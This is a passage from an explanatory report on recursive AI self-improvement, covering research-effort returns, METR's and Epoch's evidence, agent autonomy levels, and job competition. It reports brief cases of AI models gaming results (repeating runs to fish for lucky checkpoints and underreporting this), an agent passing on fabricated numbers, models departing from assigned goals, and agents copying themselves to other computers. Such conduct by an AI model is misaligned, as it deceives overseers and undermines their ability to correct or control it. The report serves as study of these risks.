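The first four steps do not establish the fifth. Suppose the first redesign adds ten points to a machine's ability, the second adds five, the third adds two and a half, and so on forever. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. To get an explosion, Good needs the further premise that each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Most of the later debate is about whether this premise is true.

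Good started with an ultraintelligent machine, which is already a superintelligence, but a machine could start the loop by being good at AI research alone. Chan, Winter and colleagues (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026) think that companies may automate AI research before most other work because it happens on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is the job AI companies know best. The loop could therefore be well under way before any system counts as an AGI.

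In a loose sense, recursive self-improvement is already happening. Ord uses the term for any loop in which AI helps to improve AI, even if people still do almost all the work. AISI's *Technical primer*, a guide from the UK's AI Security Institute dated 30 November 2026, gives a narrower meaning that is also common, which is full automation with no human intervention. Someone who announces that recursive self-improvement has begun could mean either.

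### A number for the missing premise

Researchers often express Good's missing premise as a number, r, called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency means how much AI work a company can get from a given amount of computing power.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research and computing power is fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one. Twice as many researchers share that work, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long.

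Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 1.2, the second needs about 1.78 times as much research as the first, and twice as many researchers finish it in about 10.7 months. If r is 0.7, the second needs about 2.7 times as much research, so twice as many researchers take about 16 months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 14.5 years | 53 years |
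| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 12 months | 8.6 months | 6.2 months | 19 days | 3.4 years |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. But an r above 1 does not by itself make the change sudden. With r at 1.2, it takes six doublings, or more than four and a half years, before software is improving twice as fast as at the start.

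If r stays above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, about nine years when r is 1.2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Some limit would stop the process first, much as a growing population of rabbits eventually runs out of grass. The model could still be accurate over an enormous range of ability before it failed.

### What the estimates rest on

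No company has yet handed all its research to AI, so researchers have to estimate r from history. They compare how quickly algorithms have improved at a fixed set of tasks with how quickly research effort has grown. Chan and colleagues report that one study of this kind, by Ho and Whitfill, found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research.

These estimates assume that research will yield the same returns when AI does it as it did when people did it. They also depend on figures for past efficiency gains, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that published figures differ by a factor of ten. An error in the assumed rate of improvement changes r in proportion. If efficiency had been improving at half the rate a researcher assumed, an r of 1.2 would become 0.6, and the prediction would change from an explosion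 to a slowdown.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed within Ho and Whitfill's range after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This is much faster than the table suggests, because the result also depends on the starting speed. In the simple model, for progress to become ten times faster within 18 months, the first doubling must take about 5.6 months if r is 1.9, or about 2.2 months if r is 1.2.

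A fast start is conceivable. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. How much the AI researchers could achieve depends on what else research needs.

### Experiments need computing power

AI systems that do research have to test their ideas, and the tests use the same scarce chips that train and run models. If a company had a million of these systems and no spare chips, their experiments would have to wait a long time to run.

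In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes for simplicity that research labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. On that assumption, doubling the labour alone multiplies research output by only about 1.4. In the simple model, r would then have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate. With r at 1.2, the second doubling would take about 15 months instead of 10.7. Even with r at 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, progress would slow very slightly.

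The equal weighting is only a convenient guess, and the true importance of experiments is unknown. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Experiments may not have to grow that much, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and a larger research workforce might find better ways to do this. But some ideas that work in a small model fail in a big one.

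Training time also limits the pace of progress. A large training run can take three months or more, regardless of how many researchers there are. In the simple model with r at 1.9, software takes less than three months to double by the sixth doubling, so a company could no longer train a new model from scratch for each doubling. It might instead keep improving the same model after its initial training.

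Ord shows that if each generation of AI takes a fixed three months to produce, ability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. For that to happen, the generations have to keep getting shorter. But a fixed generation time rules out only the most extreme kind of growth. If each three-month generation were ten times better than the last, AI would be 10,000 times better after a year, which would be sudden enough for most purposes. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, like a number that is squared every year (2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536).

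### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The simple model also treats research as a single kind of work, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord similarly calls the result an efficiency explosion, because the model describes the same AI getting cheaper and does not directly describe AI getting smarter.

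Tadepalli therefore divides progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. Each has its own returns to research effort, and an explosion requires both returns to be above 1.

If AI gets cheaper to run but no more capable, the tasks that still need people limit how fast AI research can go. Gains in capability alone would let AI take on more of those tasks, but a fixed stock of chips would then be spread over more work, leaving less computing power for each task.

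The tasks that still need people may not severely limit research at first. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, if AI could do half of all research tasks and computing power were unlimited, research output could rise to about six times what people produce alone. If AI could do 90 per cent of tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. The limit rises so steeply because people move to the remaining tasks, and because more work on one task can partly make up for less on another.

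To estimate how quickly capability grows, Tadepalli uses the length of tasks that AI can complete successfully half the time, which has doubled every four to seven months. The central estimate for capability returns is 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency returns it is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. With an r of 1.07, progress would barely accelerate. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second would take 11.5.

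An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. This result is useful mainly because it identifies efficiency progress as something to measure. The 49 per cent is not a forecast, because the model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, and a shortage of those could stop an explosion even if both returns were above 1.

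### Thorstad's doubts

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that supporters of an intelligence explosion have not come close to justifying the growth it requires, in which AI keeps improving at an accelerating rate until it is vastly more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, and physical resources run out. Exponential growth in computing power has also often produced only linear gains, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

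The estimates of r offer one reply to the point about ideas, because they already account for ideas becoming harder to find. An r above 1 means that the workforce grows fast enough to overcome this difficulty. Thorstad's examples come mostly from fields where the number of researchers grows slowly, such as pharmacology, where a new drug does not produce more researchers. As for slow parts of the process, Chan and colleagues cite modelling by Davidson and others in which an explosion can still happen if both software and hardware research are automated fast enough. They admit that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

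Limited resources mean that an explosion must end, though it could end far above human level. The argument about linear gains depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess, a given lead in rating means the same odds of winning at any level, so a steady rise in rating was enough to take programs from losing to amateurs to beating every human player.

Thorstad is still right that the burden of proof falls on those who predict an explosion. The replies show that one is possible, but most of them rely on simplified models and a few uncertain numbers. Better evidence would have to come from inside AI companies.

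### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gathered some of that evidence in 2026 without taking payment. Its team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

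METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. As EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged more broadly that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

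METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

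The size of the effect is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. Even among such measures, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three but not in a fourth, in which models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

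Outsiders also cannot check the central finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers must therefore partly trust METR, which has a record of disagreeing with the company. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic said in the public version of a report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

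Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. Progress comes partly from growth in training computation, which AI had not sped up. For overall progress to double in speed, software must therefore have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Researchers have also already found the easier ideas, so Cotra suggests the labour speedup may now be about ten times. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave estimates as high as 12, but METR gave these little weight because people had answered without much thought.

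Cotra says that if that speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The same calculation also gives a reason to doubt this, because if a tenfold increase in labour only doubled the rate of progress, something else, probably computing power for experiments, was already limiting research. METR also measured Anthropic while the company's computing power was growing and people were still directing the work, so the result doesn't show whether progress would accelerate on fixed computing power, as in the r model.

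### What the companies report

Other figures from the companies are consistent with this. Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026.

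The second figure matters more, because a company can have AI write nearly all its code while people still make every decision about what to write. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. That extrapolation rests on only five months of data, and AI may have taken over the easiest quarter of the work first.

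Measures of output are easy to misread too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A programmer who accepts a thousand lines from an AI where fifty would do produces more code without getting more done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) takes a better approach than counting lines. It tracks several measures together, including how researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how the company's models score on an overall capability index.

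According to AISI, in late 2026 AI agents wrote and ran code, repaired research infrastructure and carried out experiments, and in some projects they proposed and tested their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

### Can AI do the research alone?

Epoch AI tested what happens without those people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which asks an AI agent to discover a new machine learning technique and compares the result with one that human researchers had recently published. In the first version, the human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

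Epoch chose two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that had never seen the SDPO paper. It cut them off from the internet and gave each 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time, worth thousands of dollars. The models had to come up with ideas, implement them, run experiments and analyse the results.

On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. When Epoch allowed for the slowdown and counted only the part of the method within the rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that smaller improvement seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

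Both models' reported results were inflated because they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. In its working, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model). Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

The models also had trouble implementing a known method. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and both appeared to have memorised details of the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. In a separate test, Fable 5 could not match the original even though Epoch gave it the paper.

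The test covers only one discovery, and SDPO is a demanding comparison because it worked well enough to publish. Most human researchers trying to invent a training technique with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fail too. But the agents failed even when they knew the answer, so the difficulty of coming up with the idea cannot fully explain their failure.

### How both findings can be right

METR found that AI had made research much faster for people working with it. This is consistent with Epoch's finding that AI could not do a research project properly by itself.

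Suppose a researcher at Anthropic has an idea for a better way to train models. Agents write the code that afternoon and test 20 versions overnight. In the morning, the researcher notices that the best score came from a lucky run, discards it and picks a more promising version. The project might take three days instead of a month. Without the researcher, the agents might spend that night searching for lucky runs and then report the best one as a real improvement.

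METR's findings support this explanation. It judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The models also differ. METR's data included unreleased Anthropic models, while the two main models in Epoch's test were already out of date when Epoch published the results in October.

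So we should not extend either finding too far. A company can double its speed without being close to removing people from the process, and the work people still do could become the bottleneck that Tadepalli describes. But AI can matter before it runs the whole process, because a partly automated laboratory can build the models that automate more of it.

### How far apart would AGI and superintelligence be?

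Experts have not agreed on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report by the Georgetown research centre CSET on a workshop it held the previous July. The report adds that new evidence might not settle the matter, because people with different assumptions about how research works would interpret it differently. For example, the doubling in the METR result could be read as the start of an explosion, or as a sign that even ten times the labour produces little progress.

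AGI and superintelligence would probably be years apart if r is below 1, or if experiments need much more computing power as models grow. They could be years apart even if AI research accelerated sharply, because superintelligence requires much more than skill at AI research. Chan and colleagues note that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slow, costly feedback from the real world.

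For the gap to last only months, r must stay well above 1, progress must start fast, and there must be no serious shortage of computing power for experiments. Even the tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate takes a year and a half to build up. If we extend that path in the simple model, progress that would take ten years at today's pace takes about 20 months from full automation. A gap of only months would require AI to be most of the way to superintelligence when full automation began, or progress to be even faster.

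Under a strict definition of AGI, AGI and superintelligence might not be separate events, because a system's strongest abilities could be far beyond human level before its weakest one reached it. AI that does AI research makes this more likely, since it only has to be good at that research, and today's systems are much closer to that than to matching people at everything. Progress would then be very fast and uneven, with superintelligence at mathematics and software coming well before competence at some ordinary jobs.

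On the evidence to December 2026, this uneven path seems more likely than a clean jump from AGI to superintelligence. AI is clearly speeding up its own development, but the best estimates of efficiency returns are close to the dividing line, and people still judge whether the research is sound. A gap of a few years between the first system that matches most skilled adults at most tasks and superintelligence is more plausible than a gap of a few weeks or several decades. The gap could be much shorter in fields where a computer can check the answers.

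## How does an embedded tool become an autonomous agent?

People still judge results at AI laboratories partly because the companies want them to. A company could let its existing agents judge the results and choose the next experiment, which would make the agents more autonomous without making them more capable.

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, show that researchers use the word "agent" for very different systems, so the label doesn't indicate how much a system does alone. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasises that the model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent also cite a study in which people using agents were unsure when they should take over. Some hesitated to send a request at all because they couldn't tell how much the agent would do in response.

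### One request at five levels

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025).

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the user's role. To show that developers can choose the level, they imagine one agent and keep nearly everything about it fixed, including its model, its computer, and its tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. At every level, the user asks the agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in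 2022.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on demand and completes lines of code | Plans and runs the whole project |
| 2: Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data | Edit the plan and the agent's work, or take over any part |
| 3: Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, but asks which topics to explore and whether its sources are reliable | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, but not take over |
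| 4: Approver | Chooses the sources, datasets and format, and asks only for passwords and approvals | Decide in advance which actions need approval, then say yes or no |
| 5: Observer | Does everything, and finds a way round any obstacle | Read the activity log and press an emergency off switch |

The third and fourth levels are easy to confuse because the agent does most of the work in both. Before writing a report, a level 3 agent might ask the user what they want from it. A level 4 agent would decide by itself on a casual document with bullet points and only ask the user to confirm.

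In June 2025, "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" placed Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, Google's Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. Its two examples of level 5 were research systems, one of which played the video game Minecraft.

The comparison is a thought experiment, since nobody built the five versions and measured how well they worked. It still shows that the same model can operate at any level. Even a weak model can run at level 5, though its report may be terrible. A model's capability affects which levels are worth using, and the developer decides which one the user gets.

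Some very narrow machines have had a lot of autonomy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam formed competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory equipment and revised the probabilities of the hypotheses. It made new discoveries this way, but it could not have done an unrelated task such as writing a letter.

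Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with access to email, a bank account and a web browser has much more, even if it asks permission before each step. What an agent might do therefore depends on its tools as well as its supervision.

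One problem with their definition is that a "user" can be another AI. Suppose a manager asks one agent for a market report, and that agent directs ten others step by step. The ten are at level 1 because their user plans everything, but no person is involved in their work. Anthropic says its agents can already delegate hours of work to other agents. To know how involved people are, we have to trace the chain of requests back to a person.

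### Does more capability mean more autonomy?

Morris and colleagues, who proposed the "Levels of AGI" grid, have their own scale of autonomy. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. The names describe the AI's role, so a "consultant" is an AI that a person calls on, perhaps to summarise some documents. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the "consultant" is the person, whom the AI calls on while it does most of the work.

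The two groups also differ on how autonomy relates to capability. Morris and colleagues match each level of autonomy with the capability that would probably make it practical. For full autonomy, they suggest an Exceptional AGI or a superintelligence. Feng and colleagues reply that a powerful model is useful at every level of autonomy. For example, a trainee pilot might learn most from a very capable AI instructor that stays quiet until the trainee asks a question.

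This is partly a difference of emphasis, since Morris and colleagues also leave the choice of autonomy to people. But their standard for full autonomy now looks too demanding. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) describes an experiment in which AIDE², a research agent, ran by itself for eight days, rewriting its own program and testing the changes. It found seven successive improvements. AIDE² wouldn't qualify as an Exceptional AGI, but it did this work without needing a person beside it.

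Feng and colleagues propose a way to measure autonomy. A tester first runs an agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, the tester starts giving approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help, until the agent reaches that rate. The least help it needs determines its level.

This test seems to make an agent's level depend on its capability again. Suppose a council lets an unreliable agent decide parking appeals, and no official ever looks at its decisions. The agent would fail the first round of the test and need a lot of help to pass, so it would be rated level 2 or 3, even though it operates at level 5 in the council. The test measures how much help an agent needs, but people appealing against their fines also need to know how much help it gets.

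### The case for tools

Some researchers have hoped to avoid the risks of agents by building only tools, which advise people but don't act for them. The usual example is a route planner, which suggests a road but doesn't drive the car.

The engineer Eric Drexler offered the most developed version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of services can together provide general capability. One service might translate a contract, another design a bridge and a third check the design. Each does a limited job with limited time and resources, then stops. Developing new services is itself a service, so the collection can keep expanding to new tasks, and AI can speed up its own development. People could have the benefits of superintelligence without building a single agent that pursues its own long-term plans. Drexler accepted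 that someone could build such an agent, but denied that progress required one.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete tools. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two main reasons. The first is economic. A tool that recommends a share purchase must wait for a person to approve it, and by then a trading agent has bought the shares. The second is that agents learn better because they can choose what to do next. An agent can run the experiment it would learn most from, spend longer on the hard part of a problem, or look something up. A passive tool has only the data people give it.

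Events since then support Branwen's view that AI would move from tools toward agents. Anthropic says that its staff used chatbots for short pieces of code from 2023 to 2025, then agents that could edit whole files, and now use agents that run the code themselves. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents at DeepMind also choose experiments, as Branwen discussed. They control a share of the company's computing power and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. DeepMind has not disclosed how large the share is, and it keeps the agents' reasoning visible to people.

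Branwen's argument about learning was less successful at first. The first large language models got their general ability mostly from predicting text that people had already written, which is a very passive way to learn. Developers later gave the models tools and practice as agents.

Drexler's services model has a mixed record. He expected breadth to come from combining many services, but companies got much of it from one general model. Faisal reports that DeepMind has replaced separate teams for projects such as protein folding and nuclear fusion with a single general-purpose approach. But people mostly use these models much as Drexler imagined: they give them a limited job that ends when the report or code is ready. Even the 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes effort, which were agents by any definition, worked for a few days on problems that OpenAI's staff had picked.

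Branwen correctly predicted demand for agents, but an agent can still do a bounded job. Drexler's main claim, that very advanced work doesn't require a machine with lasting aims of its own, has held up so far.

### How long a job can AI do alone?

METR's measure of task length is the best-known estimate of how much work people could hand over to AI. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents try the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the time a skilled person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

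When METR introduced this measure in March 2025, the leading model could manage tasks of a little under an hour. In autumn 2026, Huxiu reported a figure of 12 hours for GPT-6, which implies that task length doubled about every five months. At an 80 per cent success rate, however, GPT-6's figure was only 70 minutes.

METR's type of curve can also give a rough idea of GPT-6's chances on other tasks. If it passes through both of those points, then for a task that takes a person t hours:

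chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / 12)^0.595)

| Time a skilled person needs | Implied chance that GPT-6 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

Someone who needs the right result 99 times out of 100 could delegate only tasks of about 20 seconds. That figure is not very reliable, because it comes from the far end of a curve drawn through two points, and some kinds of task will be much safer to delegate than others. But the calculation explains how a model can do a day's work impressively and still need someone to check the results. METR's tasks also have clearer goals than most jobs, so real work may be harder to delegate than the table suggests.

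### How much do people hand over?

Google's figures show that people can stay closely involved in coding even when they use AI heavily. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25 per cent in October 2024 and 50 per cent a year later. Human developers review the code. In November 2026 Huxiu also put the share above 75 per cent, but added that only 11.9 per cent of pull requests (batches of changes submitted for approval) had little human interaction.

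One of the two percentages is a share of code and the other is a share of batches, which can contain ten lines or ten thousand, so we can't work out how much of Google's AI-written code people barely looked at. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. It says AI is automating some parts, "but humans remain involved".

There is a similar gap at Anthropic, where AI writes 80 per cent of the code but completes 26 per cent of research and development work with little supervision. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) mentions such claims alongside Anthropic's plan to go public that November, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company planning to sell shares benefits from looking highly automated, which is a reason to be wary of the larger figures and perhaps to trust the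 smaller, less flattering ones more.

Checking all this code takes time. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, says that the bottleneck in her team has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. She learned this after working for days on a new feature and ending up with an enormous pull request.

404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes a screenshot in which an employee asks Jetski, a Google coding agent, where it got the numbers in a report. Jetski replies that a second agent working for it had "simulated" them, meaning that the second agent made them up and Jetski passed them on. One screenshot can't establish how often this happens, but it shows how an error can pass from one agent to another and go unnoticed until a person checks.

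### Three meanings of autonomy

In the stage model, "autonomy" can mean at least three things. A system may work unsupervised, choose its own goals, or get the computing power and money it needs to keep running.

Today's systems can clearly work alone, as AIDE² did for eight days. A level 5 agent would work alone by definition, but even it would start with a request from its user and decide only how to carry it out.

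Choosing goals is closer to the original meaning of autonomy, which comes from the Greek for giving oneself the law. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-level scale from 1990. A first-level system achieves the objectives people set, a second-level system also adapts to changes in its environment, and a third-level system develops its own objectives.

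Present systems show this kind of autonomy only in part. They constantly set smaller goals to reach larger ones, as DeepMind's agents do when they pick an experiment, but people still set the larger goal, which in that case is a better Gemini. King thinks human scientists are still better at identifying which questions are important and which are merely tractable. However, Adewumi and colleagues cite tests in which advanced models departed from the goals people had given them. That is worrying, though abandoning a goal in a test is far from forming and pursuing a life's ambition.

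The third kind has the least evidence behind it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes an experiment in which AI agents often copied themselves to another computer using ready-made tools. To sustain itself, a system would also have to keep finding or paying for computers for months while people tried to shut it down, and the experiment doesn't show that it could.

A system can be autonomous in one of these senses without being autonomous in the others. A computer virus can spread for years with no intelligence and no goals beyond its code. A system could also form its own goals but depend on its owner for all its computing time. When people say that AI is "becoming autonomous", they nearly always cite evidence of unsupervised work, though the fear is usually about the other two senses.

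### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people rise with a system's autonomy. At each higher level of autonomy, the user provides less input and the developer writes less of the code that determines what happens. They also argue that the usual philosophical reasons for valuing agency do not outweigh the added risk. We value a teenager's growing independence partly for the teenager's sake, but that reason does not obviously apply to an invoicing system.

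Adewumi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but draw the line elsewhere. They accept autonomous AI in general but object to systems that can develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. By that standard, a level 5 agent that only did what its user asked would not be fully autonomous. Yet they say autonomous weapons without oversight could threaten humanity's existence even at the second level, where the system merely adapts to its surroundings. If that is right, keeping AI from choosing its own goals is not enough, because unsupervised AI can be disastrous when its job is dangerous.

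A few situations favour full autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest that human intervention could make the result worse when the information is too complex for people to follow. They also think careful development may be justified inside a simulation or another closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. In most other cases they expect the risks of level 5 to outweigh the benefits, since small errors can build up uncorrected over many steps.

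They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, so a developer who later gave the agent access to a database would have to renew the certificate. Certification would not guarantee safety, because an agent that needs one click of approval before earning money illegally is about as dangerous as one that needs none if the user is willing to click.

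THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can only finish by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but it wants a revised version to guide development from 2027. The rule about failing will be the hardest to keep, because customers will see the unfinished task and may never learn what harm the model avoided.

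Commercial pressure towards autonomy also grows as AI gets faster. Suppose a job takes an agent one hour and needs ten approvals, each of which takes half an hour to arrive. The job takes six hours. If a new model does its part ten times faster, the job still takes five hours and six minutes. Removing the approvals would cut it to six minutes. With the faster model, waiting for people takes up nearly all of the job's time instead of most of it, although the agent is no more autonomous than before.

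Companies also have reasons to resist this pressure. A bad change to Google's code could cost the company far more than paying someone to review it, which helps explain why people are still involved in so many of its pull requests. As agents improve, though, reviewers will find fewer mistakes and may stop looking carefully. Feng and colleagues ask how to prevent such "meaningless rubber stamping". Someone who approves 200 requests a day without reading them has in effect moved from approver to observer. The agent is then fully autonomous, even though no one at the company decided to make it so.

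## Would autonomous AI compete with people?

An agent can work unsupervised without competing with anyone. AI and people can compete for work, resources or influence. AIDE², the research agent that ran alone for eight days, did not take anyone's job, though it used computing time that someone else might have wanted.

AI can compete with people for work without having any goals of its own, as when the online retailer stopped replacing programmers who left. AI and people can also compete for resources, for example when a data centre and a nearby town need the same water. The data centre's owners may bid for the water themselves, or they may give an AI agent a budget and tell it to keep the servers running.

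Influence means having a say in decisions that affect other people. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to sign contracts, go to court and help write and interpret laws. A landlord with a thousand legal agents could then overwhelm a tenants' group with one volunteer solicitor. People could do well in one contest and badly in another. They might keep their salaries but lose every dispute over where data centres are built.

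### Why people might keep their jobs

The usual argument that people will keep their jobs relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people should do the work for which they give up the least, even if someone else is better at everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) accepts that AI may surpass people at every task but argues that most people could still have well-paid work.

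Smith imagines a unit of computing power that can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees patients, they produce $2,200 an hour together. If they swap, and the human produces $50 an hour as an engineer, the total is $1,050. The human therefore keeps the job of doctor, even though the AI would produce five times as much value in it.

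This works because there isn't enough computing power to do both jobs. If chips become so plentiful that the price of the unit of computing power falls below $1,000, it becomes worth using AI for medicine too. If one AI appointment is worth five human ones, nobody will pay a human doctor more than a fifth of what the AI costs per appointment.

| Price of the computing power for one AI appointment | Most that a human doctor can earn in an hour |
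|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 |

In the bottom row, the doctor still has a comparative advantage and a job, but the job pays $10 an hour. Comparative advantage determines who should do which work, but it stops protecting wages once companies can add computing power cheaply enough to replace the worker.

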